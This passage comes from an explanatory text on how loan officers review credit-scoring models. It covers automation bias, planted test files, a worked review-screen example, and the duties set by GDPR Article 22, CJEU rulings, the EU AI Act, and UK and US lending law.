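Test files also change how often officers see the model make mistakes. If a very accurate model makes one real error in an officer's files for the day, adding two planted errors triples the number she could spot. This might keep her alert, as varying reliability seemed to do in the flight-simulator experiment. But it could also make the model look less accurate than it is and encourage her to override it when it is right. Telling officers that some files contain planted errors, and revealing each one the same day, would reduce that risk.

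The misleading questions in *To Trust or to Think* worked similarly. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how often people followed wrong advice. But they used the questions to compare screen designs, not to keep reviewers alert over months of work.

### Professionals and online participants

The BancaMia trial is the only one of these experiments in which professionals decided real cases.

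| Design choice | Who has tested it | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing advice | Credit committees at eight branches, on real applications | None detected beyond the 0.8 minutes that scores added |
| Pausing | 199 online participants, together with two other designs | 30 seconds per case |
| Narrowing the options | 1,600 online participants in a game | Probably none per case, but many trials to set the margin |
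| Limiting changes | Students and others in a university laboratory, and online participants | Probably none |
| Requiring a reason for an override | No direct test; records from planners and loan officers | A minute or two per override |
| Adding test cases | No direct test as a check on reviewers | The time to review each test file |

Results from online experiments may not apply to a bank. The meals experiment took 15 minutes on average, while an officer may use the same screen for years, and a pause or a warning could lose its effect once she is used to it. She also knows more and has more at stake than an online participant. The earlier comparison of automation-bias studies suggested that experts doing realistic tasks may be less likely to accept wrong advice. If so, a pause would prevent fewer errors. Dietvorst and colleagues said that research with professional forecasters would be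 especially informative.

### A review screen for one loan

The following screen design is an invented example. The applicant is the woman with the delivery business. Her predicted default risk of 12% puts her in the review band. With the usual ten-to-one costs, the break-even risk is about 9%.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. File | The officer sees the application, bank statements and credit record. The screen hides the score, the recommendation, the model's reasons and her colleagues' approval counts |
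| 2. First view | She phones the applicant and learns that the lawsuit is settled. She enters a risk of 7%, a provisional approval and a one-line reason |
| 3. Advice | The screen shows the 12% score, the recommendation to refuse and the model's main reasons: the lawsuit and a short trading history |
| 4. Facts | She marks the lawsuit as settled and attaches the court's letter. The model recalculates the risk as 10% |
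| 5. Judgement | She may move the risk by up to 3 percentage points, and lowers it to 8% |
| 6. Terms | The screen offers loans of 8,000, 9,000 or 10,000 dollars, and she picks one |

At a risk of 8%, approving the loan costs 0.80 on average and refusing costs 0.92, so the loan goes ahead. The officer can't change the ten-to-one ratio behind these costs, because the risk committee sets it for all applicants. If she had learned that the applicant's only large client was bankrupt, she would need to raise the risk estimate by much more than 3 points. To do that, she would name the fact, attach evidence and ask a second officer to confirm it.

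Even when the bank hides an applicant's score, the officer can infer that it is probably between 5% and 20%, because normally only those applicants reach her. The bank could make that inference less reliable by mixing in a few ordinary applications, which would also keep her in practice.

The system logs her first estimate, the original and recalculated scores, the model's version, the corrected fact, the final decision and the reason for it. It also records how long she took and how many files she had already read that day. These records let the bank compare her unaided estimates, the model's scores and her final estimates on the same loans.

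The officer gets the answers to test files the same day. For real loans, she gets a quarterly report showing which borrowers have missed payments, grouped by the reasons she gave for approval. After a year or two, she might learn that applicants with settled lawsuits usually repaid but those with promising business plans often didn't. The report covers only loans she approved, so it can't show whether her refusals were right.

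The bank should train the model on the borrower's repayments rather than the officer's decision, because a model that learned from her approvals as examples of good loans would repeat her mistakes. The bank should also include in the training data that the lawsuit is settled. Otherwise, the model may underestimate the risk of applicants whose lawsuits are still open.

If the extra steps add 90 seconds to an ordinary 6-minute review and the price rises in proportion, from 0.5 to 0.625, the review band for a perfect officer shrinks from 0.05–0.50 to about 0.06–0.38. For applicants with a 12% risk, the extra steps are worth their cost only if they reduce the officer's error rate by at least 6 percentage points. The bank could find out whether they do by using the longer screen for a random half of its referred files. The test files would give it a first indication long before the loans matured.

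## Legal duties to keep a person in credit decisions

The bank in the earlier examples automatically refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 20%. In many countries, a bank that does this has legal duties to the people it refuses. European Union law restricts automatic refusals, British law usually allows them if the applicant can ask for a person to intervene, and American law requires the bank to give reasons but doesn't require a person to make the decision.

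### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. It gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Under Article 22, a lender may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. Even then, she must be able to give her side, contest the result and have a person intervene.

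Suppose the woman with the delivery business applies to a German bank. If she scores 25% and the software refuses her, the bank needs one of those three justifications. If she scores 12%, an officer decides, and Article 22 seems not to apply, though that depends on how much of the decision the officer really makes.

### When the score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 for the first time in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that sells scores to lenders. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but called the details a trade secret. It also argued that only its customers made decisions.

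The Court disagreed. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to grant credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers with an insufficient score in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't owe the applicant an explanation, and the bank couldn't give one because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

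The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a lender can break it even if no applicant objects. SCHUFA therefore needs one of the three justifications for its scores. The German court had serious doubts about the national law that might supply one, because that law regulates how scores are used but not how they are produced.

Whether SCHUFA is making decisions now depends on how its customers use its scores. Suppose one bank refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with poor scores, while another asks such applicants for payslips and approves 40 of every 100. The same score determines the result at the first bank but not at the second. The Court didn't say what refusal rate makes a score decisive.

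### What the lender must explain

The Court's second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian mobile phone operator that refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which made the assessment, failed to explain it properly. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the ruling, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how, and handing over the algorithm isn't enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

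The Court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a bank automatically refuses applicants above 9%, and the woman with the delivery business scores 12%. The bank could tell her that her score would have been 10% if her record had shown the lawsuit as settled. That explains part of the score, but she would still have been refused. It would help her more to know that a settled lawsuit and another year of trading would together have lowered her score to 8%.

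Regulators enforce these duties. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025) discusses a penalty for a financial company that automatically refused credit card applications from customers with good credit, then didn't adequately explain why.

### The AI Act and the consumer credit directive

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The lender must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules do not require a person to decide each application.

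These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them for credit scoring to 2 December 2027, under a compromise text described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. It adopted the change on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Article 86 of the Act separately entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Clyde & Co also gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86, but the article covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it probably won't apply to credit scoring until December 2027 either.

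Another right takes effect sooner. From 20 November 2026, member states must apply a new consumer credit directive that lets borrowers request an explanation and a human review whenever their assessment involved automated processing. This covers far more decisions than a rule for "solely automated" ones, so a lender can't avoid the duty by having an officer approve the software's recommendation. But the directive protects only people borrowing for private purposes, so it wouldn't cover the woman's loan for her van.

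### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, then moved back towards the existing law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the new structure from the Council's first compromise text.

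The second compromise text, from April 2026, also kept the prohibition but made one exception easier to use. It is currently unclear whether an automatic refusal can be "necessary" for a contract when an officer could have made the decision. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that, under this draft, automation wouldn't have to be the only way to decide. A bank could then more safely refuse people automatically and provide an officer only for those who object.

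The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The April wording may have changed by then. For example, the April text had dropped a separate provision on using personal data for AI, but the October position restored it, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, so the existing Article 22 still applied in late October.

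### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then relaxed this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, lenders have not needed one of the three justifications for most automated decisions, although stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records. Lenders must tell applicants about significant automated decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as such involvement.

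In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, require lenders to tell applicants the decision within 30 days of a complete application. Applicants they refuse are entitled to the specific main reasons. "Your score was too low" isn't specific enough, but "too many recent missed payments" could be. An applicant who thinks a reason is based on a false record can dispute the record with the credit bureau and apply again, but has no general right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

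| Rules | May a lender refuse automatically? | What can the applicant demand? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Only with one of three justifications | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| EU consumer credit directive, from 20 November 2026 | Yes, if the GDPR allows it | An explanation and a review, even if a person was also involved |
| EU AI Act, mostly from 2 December 2027 | Yes, if the GDPR allows it | An explanation of the system's role |
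| British law | Usually | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| US law | Yes | Specific reasons |

### What makes a review meaningful

Under EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, a bank can't escape Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, adds that simply including a person is unlikely to prevent harmful results, and that organisations shouldn't use human involvement to deflect responsibility.

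Reviewers also need time and information. An officer who handles 180 files in an eight-hour day has 2 minutes and 40 seconds for each, about half the time the Colombian credit committees took. If she sees only the data that the model used, she will rarely have a good reason to disagree with the model.

The rate at which reviewers change decisions is useful evidence, but it's easy to misread. Suppose an officer reviews 100 recommended refusals and changes none. If 5% of such refusals were mistakes that she could have found, the chance that her files contained none would be below 1%, so she probably isn't looking hard enough. If only 1% were mistakes, the chance would be 37%, and she might be doing her job well. Setting a target for changed decisions would make the problem worse, because officers could meet it with bad overrides.

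A bank could test how much the model's recommendation influences officers by hiding it for a random sample of files. If officers approve 15% of the applicants in that sample whom the model would refuse, but only 1% of such applicants when they can see the recommendation, then the recommendation is largely determining their decisions. This wouldn't show which decisions were better. The legal test is whether a person really decided, and an officer can meet it while being less accurate than the model.

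### What German lenders do

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examines how people and software share decisions on German consumer loans of up to about a million euros. It draws on a roundtable with 13 experts and 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders.

The lenders used a traffic-light system that combined the bank's own data with an outside credit score, usually SCHUFA's. It showed green for approval, red for refusal and yellow when the result was unclear. Front-desk staff sent yellow cases to a risk analyst, who could consider other facts and decide largely independently of the system. The yellow cases therefore formed a review band, in which the analysts seem to have had real authority.

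Front-desk staff had much less discretion. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary by the researchers' institute, explains that they couldn't normally decide cases with a clear result. If such an employee passes on a red-light refusal that she has no power to change, her presence probably doesn't make it a human decision in law.

Staff could, however, take unusual cases out of the automated process. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who got a mortgage because a colleague told him to process the application manually. Another described a man who had accepted a severance payment and would start drawing his pension in ten months. The payment easily covered the gap, but the system recorded him as having no income. In both cases the form had no place for the decisive fact, so staff needed that fact rather than a better prediction from the same data.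 Online applicants may have nobody to tell, and one banker complained that web forms lacked a free-text field.

Discretion could also hurt applicants. An adviser described colleagues who turned down customers from a whole industry because one business in it had once defaulted. A financial researcher had heard of a lender that would refuse a consumer loan because an employee had a bad feeling, even when everything looked good. These refusals would count as human decisions, so Article 22 would not protect the applicants.

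Many of the staff didn't understand the system they were meant to correct. Some called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules and involved no machine learning. The difference matters legally because the AI Act generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, while Article 22 of the GDPR covers any automated processing. Some of these traffic-light systems may therefore never fall under Article 14 of the AI Act.

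Züger and colleagues concluded that human knowledge remains indispensable in lending, especially for exceptions. Their interviews show that people can resolve cases the software can't represent. But they collected no figures on overrides or defaults, so the study doesn't show how often people do this or whether the resulting loans are repaid. Many interviewees also had reason to think their own work important.

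### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, made a broader case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, such as notice a system's errors and correct its biases. Requiring human oversight can then do harm, because it reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a system it should have rejected. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who approved the decision rather than on those who bought or built the system.

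Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency adopts the algorithm. A bank regulator could similarly require results from a trial of officers' reviews before accepting such reviews as a safeguard.

Green wrote about governments, whereas a borrower refused by one bank can try another, though a bad SCHUFA score will count against her there too. His argument is also strongest against routine oversight, where an employee must find a few errors among many correct decisions. An applicant who contests a refusal helps find the error, because she often knows which fact is wrong or missing.

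Suppose a bank automatically refuses 70 people a day, and four of them have a serious mistake in their records. An officer who checks ten refusals at random will see about one of these mistakes every two days. If she instead checks ten refusals that applicants contest, three from people with mistakes in their records and seven from people who are merely disappointed, she will see three mistakes a day. Contests can also bring up refusals with scores far from the cutoff, which officers miss if they review only scores near it.

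Contesting a refusal works only if applicants know why the bank refused them, which is why the right to an explanation matters. Even then, some people won't complain, perhaps because they lack time or don't expect to win, and the bank may never learn about their cases. Each successful complaint also corrects only one refusal. If the model overstates the risk of every freelancer, the bank needs to fix the model, as Green's approach would require. A run of successful complaints from freelancers would be a good reason to check for such an error.
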